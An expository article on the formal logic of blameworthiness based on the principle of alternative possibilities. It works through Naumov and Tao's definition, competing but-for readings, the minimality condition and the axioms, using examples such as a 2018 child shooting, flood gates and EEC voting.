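# Formal semantics of blameworthiness based on the principle of alternative possibilities

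## The principle and the games in which it is stated

The principle of alternative possibilities is the claim that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Philosophers have debated it mainly in connection with free will. In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2018) used it to build a formal semantics of blame, an exact rule for when the sentence "this group is to blame for that" is true in a mathematical model of a situation. They and other logicians have since extended the rule to people who do not know how to prevent a harm, who would have to sacrifice something to prevent it, or who act one after another.

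The first example is a real case from Muscoy, California. On the morning of 20 July 2018, a four-year-old boy accidentally shot his two-year-old cousin with a handgun, and she died within the hour. Investigators concluded that the girl's grandfather had left the gun where the children could reach it, according to the San Bernardino County Sheriff's Department's *Investigation continues into the accidental shooting of a two year old* (2018). They arrested him for child endangerment and for possessing a firearm as a felon. ABC7's *4-year-old shoots, kills toddler cousin in IE; grandpa arrested* reported that he was released on bail the following Tuesday, with no court date on record, so the example relies on an arrest rather than a verdict.

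The two charges relate him to what happened in different ways. By having a gun, he guaranteed that he was breaking the law. Earlier logics of responsibility already covered this relation, in which an agent's action guarantees a result. Nothing he did guaranteed the girl's death, and he plainly never wanted it. People who blame him for her death do so because he could have put the gun in a safe place and didn't. Naumov and Tao set out to capture this second relation.

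### Why the principle seemed true

Frankfurt (1969) gave the principle its name and standard wording in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, though later writers changed his "alternate" to "alternative". It states that a person is "morally responsible for what he has done only if ...". Frankfurt rejected the principle, citing cases in which someone acts on their own, but a backup would have made them act the same way if they hadn't. He conceded that practically nobody else doubted it and that some philosophers considered it an a priori truth.

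The agreement was useful because compatibilists and incompatibilists shared it. The standard argument that determinism rules out responsibility has two premises, which *The Principle of Alternate Possibilities* (2020) sets out: responsibility requires that one could have done otherwise, and nobody could have done otherwise if causes determined the action. For a long time the two sides argued almost entirely about the second premise. The first was widely accepted, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) counts the Stoics, Augustine, Aquinas and Hobbes among the dissenters.

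Much of the principle's appeal comes from ordinary excuses, such as "I had no choice" and "I couldn't help it", which often succeed in deflecting blame. If Kurt steals John's lunch, John may resent it, but resentment seems out of place if somebody brainwashed Kurt into the theft. A critic can answer that brainwashed people lack more than alternatives, and that they may be excused because they lack something else, such as a normal capacity to weigh reasons. Frankfurt's own diagnosis was similar. He thought that a coerced person's lack of alternatives does not explain their lack of responsibility, but that it is easy to conclude that it does because the two typically occur together.

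Another argument for the principle starts from the maxim that "ought" implies "can". Suppose Kristin robs a bank. If she is blameworthy for the robbery, she ought not to have committed it. If she ought not to have committed it, she could have refrained, since nobody is obliged to do the impossible. So if she is blameworthy, she could have refrained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this establishes at most half of the principle. People who do something admirable have acted as they ought, so the maxim doesn't show that they had an alternative. That half is enough for a theory of blame alone, so the argument supports the logicians' project better than it supports the full principle.

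### Blame, cause, law and duty

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility": role, cause, liability and capacity. *Hart on Responsibility* examines this scheme. To be blameworthy for something is to be a proper target of blame for it, which is close to Hart's third sense, liability, in its moral form.

Causing a harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy for it. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) describes a visitor who knocks over a Ming vase because a child has run down the hall and shoved him into it. The visitor's body broke the vase, but he is not to blame. In Muscoy, the boy fired the gun, but at four he lacks the capacity that blame presupposes. People instead hold the grandfather to account, although he did not fire it.

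A formal account of blame cannot rely on court verdicts, because people can be legally liable without being blameworthy and blameworthy without being liable. English courts can convict a man of being drunk on a highway even though police officers carried him there. Naumov and Tao describe blameworthiness as tightly connected to liability for negligence and cite Goudkamp (2004), *The Spurious Relationship Between Moral Blameworthiness and Liability for Negligence*, in support, but Goudkamp argues nearly the reverse. He observes that courts hold an insane defendant, whom few people would condemn, to a standard of care that the defendant could not possibly meet. An exceptionally gifted surgeon who carelessly injures a patient, on the other hand, escapes liability if the operation was still up to the level of a reasonable surgeon, even though many people would reproach the surgeon.

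A duty exists whether or not anything goes wrong. A lifeguard has a duty even on an afternoon when no swimmer gets into difficulty and there is nothing to blame anyone for. It is harder to say whether blame presupposes a duty. The games below contain no duties, so an account of blame that uses only the elements of these games cannot refer to them.

### Agents, actions and plays

A game here is any situation in which one or more agents each choose an action and an outcome follows. In a strategic, or one-shot, game, each agent chooses once, without seeing what the others choose. Game theorists normally add a ranking of the outcomes for each agent. Naumov and Tao leave the rankings out, so what an agent wanted or intended doesn't affect whether the agent is blameworthy.

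The set of agents is fixed. A coalition is any subset of the agents, including the empty set and the full set, and its members need not have agreed to anything. A game is a tuple (Δ, Ω, P, π), where Δ is the set of actions and Ω is the set of outcomes. An action profile of a coalition assigns one action to each member, and a complete action profile assigns one to every agent. P is the set of plays, where a play is a complete action profile together with an outcome that the rules allow for it. π specifies the plays on which each basic statement is true.

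In the gun case the grandfather is the only agent, so a complete action profile is his choice to hide the gun or expose it. The girl ends up alive or dead. Of the four conceivable pairs of action and outcome, three are plays: (hide, alive), (expose, alive) and (expose, dead). Leaving out (hide, dead) amounts to assuming that a hidden gun kills nobody. If that pair were included, to allow for a boy who finds the hiding place, neither of the grandfather's actions would guarantee the girl's life.

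The last two plays have the same action but different outcomes, so the game is nondeterministic, meaning that more than one outcome may be possible even after every agent has chosen. Logicians who study the power of groups usually exclude such games. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) lists determinism, the requirement that a joint action of all the agents has exactly one outcome, among the field's three standard assumptions. Naumov and Tao drop this assumption and also allow a joint action of all the agents to have no outcome, as when a system halts before reaching one.

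One could restore determinism in the gun case by making the boy a second agent, whose choice to pull the trigger or leave the gun alone decides whether his cousin lives. But he would then have the power to prevent her death, and an account of blame based only on that power would blame a four-year-old. The nondeterministic game avoids this by treating his shot as something that may or may not happen once the gun is within reach. The game also omits other people. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that several adults were in the house, and a fuller game might give each of them actions too. The modeller must decide who counts as an agent, and with which options, before applying any definition of blame to the case.

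Statements in this framework are true or false of plays, whereas in most earlier work they are true or false of outcomes. For example, knowing that the girl is alive does not settle whether "he hid the gun or the girl died" is true, because she survives both in a play where he hid the gun and in one where he did not.

| Play | The girl died | He hid the gun or the girl died | If he hid the gun, the girl lived |
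|---|---|---|---|
| (hide, alive) | false | true | true |
| (expose, alive) | false | false | true |
| (expose, dead) | true | true | true |

### What a group can force

The phrase "could have" still needs a formal counterpart, and mere possibility is too weak. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is logically possible for a skydiver who has left the plane to float in mid-air, but floating is not in her power. Likewise, the girl lives in the second play although the gun lies exposed, but only by luck. By contrast, she lives in every play in which the grandfather hides the gun.

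The general form of this idea comes from the logician Marc Pauly. In his *Logic for Social Software* (2001), a coalition is effective for a set of outcomes if its members have a joint strategy that guarantees an outcome in that set whatever everyone else does. In one of his examples, three players choose simultaneously: player 1 picks the top or bottom row, player 2 picks the left, middle or right column, and player 3 picks one of two tables. The outcome s₂ occurs exactly when players 1 and 2 choose either top and middle or bottom and left, whichever table player 3 picks. For each row, player 2 has a column that produces s₂, but no single column works against both rows, and player 2 must choose without seeing player 1's choice. Pauly therefore does not count player 2 as able to force s₂. Players 1 and 2 together can force it by choosing the bottom row and the left column.

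Pauly's notion of power is a demanding standard. Given what player 1 did, player 2 would have reached s₂ by choosing another column. That is one natural sense in which player 2 "could have done otherwise", but Pauly's notion excludes it.

A more familiar example is voting under the Treaty of Rome, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) discusses. In the six-member European Economic Community, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed twelve votes to pass. The three large countries could pass it together whatever the others did, and no country could pass it alone. Blocking a proposal took fewer votes. If France and Belgium both voted against it, the other four countries had only eleven votes. (The encyclopedia says that coalitions with fewer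 than twelve votes have no power at all, which overlooks this power to block.) To prevent something is to force the game into outcomes where it does not happen. A coalition may be able to do this without being able to bring the thing about, and blame for a harm depends on the power to prevent it.

Pauly introduced a formal language, Coalition Logic, that expresses these facts about power with modal operators. In ordinary logic, whether "p and q" is true in a situation depends only on whether p and q are true in that situation. A modal operator also forms a new statement from an existing one, but the truth of the new statement can depend on other situations as well. Pauly's modal operator [C] forms the statement [C]φ, which is true if coalition C can force φ. This depends on what would happen under choices that the agents may never make. The language is still in use, and *A Logic of Inability*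 (2026) starts from the same one-step games.

Naumov and Tao use two kinds of operator. The simpler one, N, expresses necessity. N φ is true if φ is true on every play of the game. Only the last of the three statements in the table is necessary, since each of the others fails on at least one play. The other kind, B_C, expresses blame for a coalition C. B_C φ is true, roughly, if φ is true and C had a strategy to prevent it.

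Frankfurt left "could have done otherwise" unanalysed and admitted in a footnote that this might look like piracy. Suppose a mugger demands Keyne's money or his life, and Keyne hands over his wallet. He could have refused in the sense that his arm was under his control, but he could not have refused given that he valued his life far above the money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not clear whether he could have done otherwise. In a game there is always an answer, but it depends partly on whether the modeller includes refusal among Keyne's actions, which can be just as hard to decide.

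The formal version also makes a stronger claim than the principle it comes from. The principle states one requirement for blame and allows for others, whereas under Naumov and Tao's rule a true statement and an unused power to prevent it are enough. Yet a driver who steers into a parked car as the only way to miss a child, a case from *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, could have left the car undamaged and does not deserve blame for hitting it. If Frankfurt was right, there are also people who deserve blame although they had no such power. The questions are therefore whether games can give "could have done otherwise" an exact meaning, and whether blame defined in that way falls on the people who deserve it.

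## The definition of blame in a one-shot game

Naumov and Tao define blame with one clause about the plays of a game (Δ, Ω, P, π). Each play in P is a pair (δ, ω) of a complete action profile δ and an outcome ω.

The expression (δ, ω) ⊩ φ means that φ is true on the play (δ, ω). If s is an action profile of a coalition C, then s =_C δ means that every member of C has the same action in s as in δ. "Not" and "if … then" follow the usual rules. Naumov and Tao give the following clause for blame.

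(δ, ω) ⊩ B_C φ if and only if

1. (δ, ω) ⊩ φ, and
2. there is an action profile s of C such that, for every play (δ′, ω′) in P, if s =_C δ′, then φ is false on (δ′, ω′).

C is blameable for φ if φ is true and the members of C had a combination of actions that would have made φ false, whatever the other agents did and however chance turned out. In the gun case, the grandfather is blameable for the girl's death on the play (expose, dead), because she dies on that play but does not die on any play where he hides the gun. On (expose, alive), he acts the same way but is not blameable for her death, because she does not die.

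The clause implies, without stating it, that at least one member of a blameable coalition C departed from s. If C had played s, then s =_C δ, so φ would be false on (δ, ω) by condition 2, which contradicts condition 1. A single blameable agent therefore had an action that would have prevented φ and did not take it, which is how the definition expresses "could have done otherwise".

The same argument shows that the empty coalition is never blameable. Its only action profile is the empty one, which trivially agrees with every play. Condition 2 would therefore require φ to be false on every play, which is impossible because a coalition can be blamed for φ only on a play where φ is true.

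Condition 2 does not mention the actual play (δ, ω), so whether a coalition had a strategy to prevent φ is the same for every play of the game. A coalition is therefore blameable for φ either on every play where φ is true or on none. This makes blameworthiness easy to calculate, but the other agents' actual actions do not affect whether a coalition had the power to prevent φ.

If a complete action profile can have no outcome, an agent can be blameable even for a tautology. Suppose an operator, the only agent, can switch a system off before it reaches any outcome. No play contains that action, so every statement is vacuously false on all the plays that contain it. On the plays where the system runs, the operator is therefore blameable for every true statement, including "the alarm rang or it didn't". Naumov and Tao acknowledge that if they required every complete action profile to have an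 outcome, they would have to add the axiom that nobody is blameable for a tautology. Their later games include that requirement, which seems the better choice, since nobody can prevent a tautology in any ordinary sense. Every combination of actions in the examples below has an outcome.

### Why blame is about plays

To blame someone for a flood is to claim that the flood happened and that the person could have prevented it. Coalition Logic is not suited to combining these claims, because its formulas are true or false at a single moment and its power operator refers to what a coalition can do next. Suppose φ is "the valley is under water". After the flood, φ ∧ [C]¬φ is true if the valley is under water and coalition C can drain it, even if C could not have prevented the flood.

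In *An Epistemic Logic of Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao (2020) let formulas describe plays. A play records the agents' choices and the outcome, and the other plays in P show what else could have happened. Naumov and Tao also consider the alternative of adding an operator for the past, so that a formula could express that C once had the power to prevent φ. However, this would change Pauly's semantics substantially, because the truth of a formula would depend on the whole history of earlier states.

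A play includes actions as well as an outcome because people can be to blame for either. Let φ be "he exposed the gun". The grandfather is blameable for φ on (expose, alive), since he could have hidden the gun, but not on (hide, alive), where φ is false. Both plays have the same outcome, so outcomes alone would not be enough to distinguish them. Blaming him on the first play, although nobody was hurt, is close to how people talk about carelessness that does no harm.

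In the 2018 version of the framework, every play starts from the same initial state, so a play is a pair of a complete action profile and an outcome. The 2020 version allows several initial states, so a play is a triple of an initial state, a complete action profile and an outcome. A coalition may then be able to prevent something in one initial state but not in another. Naumov and Tao needed this addition to represent agents who are unsure which initial state they are in.

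### Two floods

Two small games show how the definition treats groups. In both, Ann and Ben each decide whether to open their own gate, without seeing what the other does. In the two-gate game, a flood follows only if both open their gates.

| Ann | Ben | Result | Blameable for the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| opens | opens | flood | Ann; Ben; Ann and Ben together |
| opens | keeps shut | no flood | nobody |
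| keeps shut | opens | no flood | nobody |
| keeps shut | keeps shut | no flood | nobody |

The flood happens on only one play, where both gates are open. Ann is blameable on that play because keeping her gate shut would have prevented the flood, whatever Ben did. Ben is blameable for the same reason. The pair is blameable too, since together they could have prevented the flood by keeping at least one gate shut.

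*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses a game with the same structure, taken from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Two factories each decide whether to pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do. If both pollute, each is responsible for the dead fish because it could have saved them by not polluting. More than two people can be responsible at once. In an example from *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), launching missiles requires a president's authorisation and then two officers to turn their keys. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible because any one of them could have prevented it.

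In the one-gate game, a single open gate is enough to cause the flood.

| Ann | Ben | Result | Blameable for the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| opens | opens | flood | Ann and Ben together |
| opens | keeps shut | flood | Ann and Ben together |
| keeps shut | opens | flood | Ann and Ben together |
| keeps shut | keeps shut | no flood | nobody |

Now neither of them is blameable alone on any play. If Ann keeps her gate shut, Ben may still open his, so she has no action that guarantees a dry valley. Ben is in the same position. Together they can prevent the flood by keeping both gates shut, so the pair is blameable on all three flood plays. Group blame therefore does not imply that any individual member is blameable.

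The second row is the hardest to accept. Ann opens her gate, Ben keeps his shut, and the valley floods. Ann let the water in, yet she is not blameable on her own. The pair of Ann and Ben is blameable, even though Ben did nothing harmful and followed his part of the pair's strategy for preventing the flood. The argument above shows only that at least one member of a blameable coalition departed from the strategy, and here that was Ann.

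The verdict on the pair is less strange if one recalls that a coalition is just a set of agents. Calling the pair blameable means that they had a joint power they did not use, which is true even though Ben did his part. But a reader cannot learn from this verdict whom to reproach. The verdict on Ann is more troubling, since the only thing that went wrong is that she opened the gate.

Clemency decisions in the United States can have the same structure. According to Jiang and Naumov, in many states a prisoner on death row is spared only if the clemency board and the governor both support the petition. Withholding support corresponds to opening a gate. If the two decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the prisoner is spared. A governor who refuses a petition that the board has supported is therefore not blameable alone for the execution, even though only the governor's refusal prevented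 clemency.

### Two readings of "could have prevented"

The second row causes trouble because Naumov and Tao count agents as able to prevent something only if they have an action that prevents it whatever the others do. Jiang and Naumov state explicitly that being able to do otherwise means having an action that guarantees prevention "no matter how the other agents act". One can also ask whether a different action would have prevented the flood given what the others did. Lawyers and philosophers use this kind of but-for test for causation, asking here whether the flood would have happened but for Ann's action.

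Lorini and Schwarzentruber, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Counterfactual Emotions*, adopt the but-for reading. They published a longer treatment of the subject as a journal article with the same title in 2011. Their framework is STIT logic, short for "seeing to it that", in which [J]χ means that the members of group J, by what they actually do, make sure that χ is true whatever everyone else does. They define "J could have prevented χ" as

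χ ∧ ¬[AGT \ J]χ,

where AGT is the set of all agents and AGT \ J contains everyone outside J. The formula is true if χ is true and the people outside J did not guarantee χ by their own choices. This left room for J to act in a way that made χ false. The resulting notion depends on the choices that people actually made, so, as Lorini and Schwarzentruber point out, Coalition Logic cannot express it.

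The two readings differ in the plays on which φ must be false. Naumov and Tao require an action profile s of C such that φ is false on every play (δ′, ω′) with s =_C δ′. The but-for reading requires an s such that φ is false on every such play where everyone outside C acts as they did on the actual play.

If s keeps φ false whatever the others do, it keeps φ false when they do what they actually did. A coalition that satisfies Naumov and Tao's definition therefore satisfies the but-for reading. The converse fails in the second row of the one-gate game. Given that Ben kept his gate shut, Ann would have prevented the flood by shutting hers, but she had no action that would have prevented it for every choice Ben could have made. The two readings coincide for the coalition of all agents, because nobody is outside it.

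| Flood play | Could have prevented it whatever the others did | Could have prevented it given what the others did |
|---|---|---|
| Two-gate game, both open | Ann; Ben; the pair | Ann; Ben; the pair |
| One-gate game, both open | the pair | the pair |
| One-gate game, only Ann opens | the pair | Ann; the pair |
| One-gate game, only Ben opens | the pair | Ben; the pair |

The readings also agree whenever one person's choice alone determines the outcome. Jiang and Naumov describe a road accident in which Naumov's uncle braked for a yellow light and a lorry behind him, too heavy to stop in time, hit his car and injured him. In their model, the vehicles collide if and only if the uncle brakes, whatever the lorry driver does. On both readings, the uncle could have prevented the collision and the lorry driver couldn't.

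The choice between the two approaches can decide whether an individual is to blame, as the last two rows of the table show. They are easily treated as one because both formalise the idea that someone could have prevented what happened. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023), for instance, cites Lorini and Schwarzentruber together with Naumov and Tao as work on counterfactual responsibility in strategic games.

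### The case for each reading

When only Ann opens her gate, she is to blame under the but-for reading. This is the natural verdict, because only her action made the difference. The reading also suits someone who assigns responsibility after the event, knowing what everyone did. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) separates responsibility an agent might incur by a choice from responsibility others attribute to the agent once the results are known. To attribute responsibility for letting something happen, it holds the environment's choice fixed and checks whether the agent could have prevented the result by choosing differently. Naumov and Tao's reading, by contrast, excuses Ann because of something Ben might have done but didn't.

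The best cases for Naumov and Tao's reading are those in which agents would have had to guess what others were doing. Lorini and Schwarzentruber imagine two people who look after a plant, which dies of too much water if both water it and dries out if neither does. If both water it, each could have saved it by doing nothing, given what the other did. But neither could see what the other was doing, and the plant would also have died if both had done nothing. On Naumov and Tao's reading, neither is blameable alone, but the pair is, because together they could have arranged for just one of them to water it.

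In rock-paper-scissors, a player who shows rock against paper could have avoided losing by showing scissors, so on the but-for reading the player could have prevented the loss. Lorini and Schwarzentruber developed their definition to analyse regret, and the result suits regret well because the player wanted to win and now knows which move would have won. It suits blame much less well, because nobody reproaches a player for failing to guess the opponent's move, and no move is safe against all three of the opponent's possible moves.

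Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, define both readings within one framework. Their example is matching pennies, where two players independently choose heads or tails, and the event is that their choices differ. If one chooses heads and the other tails, either could have prevented the mismatch by choosing differently, but neither could have known that. Baier and colleagues call each player "causally" responsible and reserve "strategic" responsibility for a coalition that had the power to prevent the event given what its members knew. They avoid the word "blameworthiness" because their theory leaves out values and intentions. Separating the two kinds of responsibility seems sensible. The but-for reading concerns whose action made a difference, whereas Naumov and Tao's reading concerns who had a reliable way to avoid the result when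 choosing, which is closer to blame.

The two questions can have different answers even when one person could have guaranteed that the outcome was prevented. In a game from Cao and Naumov's *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games*, Alice and Bob each choose among three actions, and some combinations start a fire. Alice chooses a₂, Bob chooses b₃, and a fire starts. Alice is blameable because her action a₁ would have prevented a fire whatever Bob did. Bob had no such action. But the combination of a₂ and b₂ is safe, so on the but-for reading Bob could also have prevented the fire, by choosing b₂. To do so deliberately, he would have had to predict Alice's choice, whereas she did not need to predict his. Naumov and Tao's reading captures this difference.

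The but-for reading also has a familiar weakness when both gates are open in the one-gate game. If Ann had kept hers shut, the valley would still have flooded through Ben's, and vice versa, so neither could have prevented the flood given what the other did. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where each of two causes is enough by itself. Baier and colleagues give the example of two assassins, unaware of each other, who each fire a fatal shot at the same person at the same moment. They observe that law and morality would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrives first. But under the but-for test neither is responsible alone, because neither could have saved the victim by holding fire.

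Naumov and Tao's reading also fails to blame either assassin individually, since neither had an action that guaranteed the victim's survival. On both readings, only the pair could have prevented the death. Ann's individual excuse in the one-gate game also depends on Ben under both readings. She has an excuse on the but-for reading if Ben did open his gate, while on Naumov and Tao's reading it is enough that he could have opened it.

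A definition can avoid both excuses if it starts from what people's actions guaranteed. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) acknowledges that the but-for test can fail under overdetermination, and defines "contributive responsibility" in this way. An agent bears it for φ if the agent belongs to some group whose actions were sufficient to guarantee φ, while the actions of the rest of that group were not. In the one-gate game, Ann's opening is sufficient by itself, so she is responsible if she opens her gate, whether or not Ben opens his. Ben is not responsible if he keeps his shut, because no group needs his action to guarantee the flood. In the two-gate game, the two openings are sufficient together but not alone, so both agents are responsible.

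Most people would expect these verdicts in all four rows. However, the definition no longer relies on the principle of alternative possibilities, because an assassin can bear contributive responsibility for a death he had no power to prevent. Those who think blame requires the power to prevent will see this as confusing blame with contribution, while those who think both assassins are plainly to blame will count it as evidence against the principle.

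### The minimality condition

Under the clause as it stands, any coalition that contains a blameable coalition is also blameable. The extra members can do anything, because the original members' strategy prevents the outcome whatever others do. Suppose the two-gate game has a third agent, Carl, whose choices don't affect the water. When Ann and Ben both open their gates, the pair of Ann and Carl is blameable, and so is the pair of Ben and Carl. Of the eight possible coalitions of the three agents, the six that contain Ann or Ben are blameable.

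Naumov and Tao knew about this feature and at first defended it. In the version of their paper published in the AAAI conference proceedings in July 2019, they explain that, unlike Halpern, they do not require the coalition to be a minimal one that could have prevented the outcome. They appeal to ordinary English, quoting the headline "Millennials being blamed for decline of American cheese", which does not imply that every millennial dislikes American cheese.

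*An Epistemic Logic of Blameworthiness* (2020) added a minimality condition to the definition. Without the part about knowledge, the condition is as follows.

3. For every proper subset D of C and every action profile s of D, there is a play (δ′, ω′) in P such that s =_D δ′ and φ is true on (δ′, ω′).

This means that no smaller group within C could have prevented φ. Naumov and Tao describe the requirement as natural in many settings, including legal ones. Cao and Naumov keep it to avoid blaming a coalition for the failure of one of its subsets. Carl adds nothing to Ann's power when the two form a group, so the condition removes him.

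In the two flood tables, the minimality condition changes only one verdict. When both gates are open in the two-gate game, Ann and Ben remain blameable individually, but the pair is no longer blameable, because either of them could have prevented the flood alone. Nothing changes in the one-gate game. Preventing the flood there takes both people, so the pair is already minimal, and Ben still belongs to it when he keeps his gate shut. The condition excludes people whose cooperation was unnecessary for prevention, but not people who were ready to cooperate or who did everything that prevention required of them.

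The condition also does not change any verdict about a single agent, because the only proper subset of a one-member coalition is the empty set, which cannot prevent anything that actually happens. Adopting the condition therefore affects only verdicts about groups and does not resolve the problem with Ann's individual blame in the one-gate game.

There can be several minimal coalitions, and they can overlap. Jiang and Naumov describe a salsa team of one woman and two men, each of whom has a red, a white and a blue costume. At the opening ceremony, the team must present a woman and a man in the same colour. The three forget to coordinate, turn up in three different colours and are eliminated. None of them could have guaranteed a match alone. The woman and either man could have done so by agreeing on a colour, but the two men could not, since she might have worn the third colour. Under the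 original definition, the blameable coalitions are the woman with the first man, the woman with the second man, and all three together. The minimality condition leaves only the two pairs. The woman belongs to both because no group without her could have guaranteed a match.

When the number of agents is finite, the two definitions carry the same information. A coalition is blameable in the original sense exactly when it has a subset, possibly the whole coalition, that is blameable in the minimal sense. Removing unnecessary members one at a time until every remaining member is necessary produces such a subset. With infinitely many agents, this procedure may never end. Suppose infinitely many people each control a gate, and the valley stays dry exactly if infinitely many gates are shut. Any infinite coalition can prevent a flood, even after losing a member, so no minimal coalition exists. After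 a flood, every infinite coalition would be blameable in the original sense, but no coalition would be blameable in the minimal sense. Naumov and Tao's 2020 paper assumes a finite set of agents, which excludes such cases.

People often assign blame without requiring minimality, as Naumov and Tao still acknowledge in 2020, citing the same headline about cheese. Suppose a shop will stop selling a cheese unless at least six of its ten regular customers buy it. None of them buys it, so the shop drops it. People would naturally blame the customers. Under the original definition, the ten customers are blameable as a group, because they could have kept the cheese on sale by buying it. With the minimality condition they are not, since six would have been enough. Instead, each of the 210 possible groups of six is blameable, but people would not ordinarily blame the customers in that way.

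The minimality condition also gives an awkward result if Ann and Ben planned the flood in the two-gate game together. People would then want to blame them as a pair, but under the condition the pair is not blameable, because either of them could have prevented the flood alone. A definition that refers only to actions and outcomes cannot distinguish this case from one in which two strangers happened to open their gates on the same day. The condition works best for the narrower task of identifying the smallest groups that could have prevented the outcome.

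## The logic of blame: its axioms and what they commit one to

Naumov and Tao gave eight axioms for their original definition of blame, which has no minimality condition. The axioms hold in every game, whoever the agents are and whatever they do, and Naumov and Tao proved that every general truth about necessity and blame follows from them. Anyone who accepts the definition therefore has to accept all eight, and a convincing counterexample to any of them counts against the definition too.

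The formulas combine basic statements using "not", "if … then", N and B_C. The abbreviation N̄ φ stands for ¬N ¬φ, which means that φ is true on at least one play. The symbol ⊤ stands for a tautology and ⊥ for a contradiction.

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | N φ → φ and B_C φ → φ | What is necessary is true, and a coalition is blameable only for what is true. |
| Distributivity | N(φ → ψ) → (N φ → N ψ) | If φ is necessary and implies ψ on every play, ψ is necessary. |
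| Negative Introspection | ¬N φ → N ¬N φ | If φ is not necessary, it is necessary that φ is not necessary. |
| None to Blame | ¬B_∅ φ | The empty coalition is never blameable. |
| Joint Responsibility | N̄ B_C φ ∧ N̄ B_D ψ → (φ ∨ ψ → B_{C∪D}(φ ∨ ψ)), if C and D have no member in common | If C is blameable for φ on some play and D for ψ on some play, the two together are blameable for "φ or ψ" whenever it is true. |
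| Blame for Cause | N(φ → ψ) → (B_C ψ → (φ → B_C φ)) | A coalition blameable for ψ is blameable for every true statement that implies ψ on every play. |
| Monotonicity | B_C φ → B_D φ, if C ⊆ D | A larger coalition is blameable for whatever a part of it is blameable for. |
| Fairness | B_C φ → N(φ → B_C φ) | A coalition blameable for φ on one play is blameable for it on every play where φ is true. |

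The system also contains the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic and two rules of inference. Modus Ponens leads from φ and φ → ψ to ψ. Necessitation leads from φ to N φ if φ is a theorem.

### The simpler axioms

Truth, Distributivity and Negative Introspection give N the standard logic of necessity, S5. In the gun case, "if he hid the gun, the girl lived" is necessary, so by Truth it holds on the actual play, whichever that is. If hiding the gun were the grandfather's only action, "he hid the gun" would also be necessary, and by Distributivity so would "the girl lived". But he has a second action, so "he hid the gun" is not necessary. This is a fact about the whole set of plays, so it holds on every play, as Negative Introspection requires.

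The half of Truth that concerns blame restates condition 1 of the definition. However carelessly the grandfather stores his gun, he is not blameable for the girl's death while she is alive. None to Blame holds because the empty coalition cannot prevent anything that happens. If lightning burns down a barn that nobody could have protected, the empty coalition is not blameable for the fire. The axiom is needed, though it sounds obvious, because the empty coalition is a subset of every other coalition. By Monotonicity, if it were blameable for something, every coalition would be too.

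Carl belongs to a blameable pair in the two-gate game because of monotonicity, even though his choices have no effect on the water. In the 2019 version of their paper on the cost of prevention, Cao and Naumov concede that one may question whether a larger group should take the blame for the wrongs of a part. They again defend the principle by pointing to how the press writes about millennials, whom it also blames for falling sales of beer, paper napkins and motorcycles. This shows how people talk, but not that it is fair to blame millennials who ride motorcycles for the fall in motorcycle sales.

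Fairness is more contentious than it sounds. It holds because condition 2 of the definition never mentions the actual play. Suppose the grandfather has a third option, putting the gun on a high shelf that the boy usually can't reach. If the boy climbs up and shoots his cousin, the grandfather is blameable for her death, just as if he had left the gun on the table, because in both cases he could have locked it away. Most people would reproach him less for using the shelf. Fairness does not allow for this difference, because what he actually did affects his blameworthiness only by affecting whether φ is true.

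Fairness also distinguishes the two readings of "could have prevented", because it fails on the but-for reading, which holds the other agents' choices fixed. In the one-gate game, the flood happens whether Ann alone opens her gate or Ben opens his too, but on this reading she could have prevented it only in the first case. Anyone who wants to blame Ann only when her own choice made the difference must therefore give up Fairness.

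### Combining two groups

The Joint Responsibility axiom explains why Ann and Ben are blameable as a pair for the flood in the one-gate game. Let φ be "Ann's gate is open" and ψ be "Ben's gate is open". Ann is blameable for φ on some play and Ben is blameable for ψ on some play, not necessarily the same one. The valley floods exactly when φ ∨ ψ is true, so the axiom implies that the pair is blameable for the flood on every play where it occurs.

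Naumov and Tao's proof combines the two groups' strategies. It assumes that C and D share no members, that the two premises hold, and that φ ∨ ψ is true on the actual play.

1. Since C is blameable for φ on some play, it has an action profile s₁ such that φ is false on every play where the members of C act according to s₁.
2. For the same reason, D has an action profile s₂ that makes ψ false on every play where its members follow it.
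3. Let s be the profile of C ∪ D in which the members of C act as in s₁ and the members of D as in s₂. Nobody belongs to both groups, so s gives each agent exactly one action.
4. On every play that agrees with s, both φ and ψ are false, and so φ ∨ ψ is false. The coalition C ∪ D therefore had a strategy to prevent φ ∨ ψ. Since φ ∨ ψ is true, C ∪ D is blameable for it.

The third step fails if the groups overlap. For example, a lifeguard sees two swimmers in trouble at opposite ends of a beach and has time to rescue either one, but not both. He stays in his chair and both drown. He is blameable for the first swimmer's death and for the second's, but not for the fact that at least one of them died, because he couldn't have prevented that. These verdicts are right, but without the restriction to disjoint groups, the axiom would imply that he is blameable for that fact too.

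Pauly's logic of group power contains a similar principle, Cooperation: if disjoint groups C and D can force φ and ψ respectively, then together they can force φ ∧ ψ. Joint Responsibility is the version for prevention, since preventing "φ or ψ" means making both false. Naumov and Tao also see a remote resemblance to a principle from logics of seeing to it, in which agents are responsible for what their actions guarantee. In those logics, if two disjoint groups can each be responsible for something, there is a play in which both are responsible. This principle fails for blame. Ann can be blameable for "only Ann's gate is open" and Ben for "only Ben's gate is open", but no play makes both statements true.

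### A death and rain

Under the Blame for Cause axiom, anyone blameable for a statement is also blameable for any stronger statement that is true. In the two-gate game, the valley floods only if both gates are open, so "the valley floods" implies "Ann's gate is open" on every play. Ann is blameable for opening her gate, so if the valley floods, she is also blameable for the flood. The axiom holds because a strategy that guarantees a statement is false also guarantees that any stronger statement is false.

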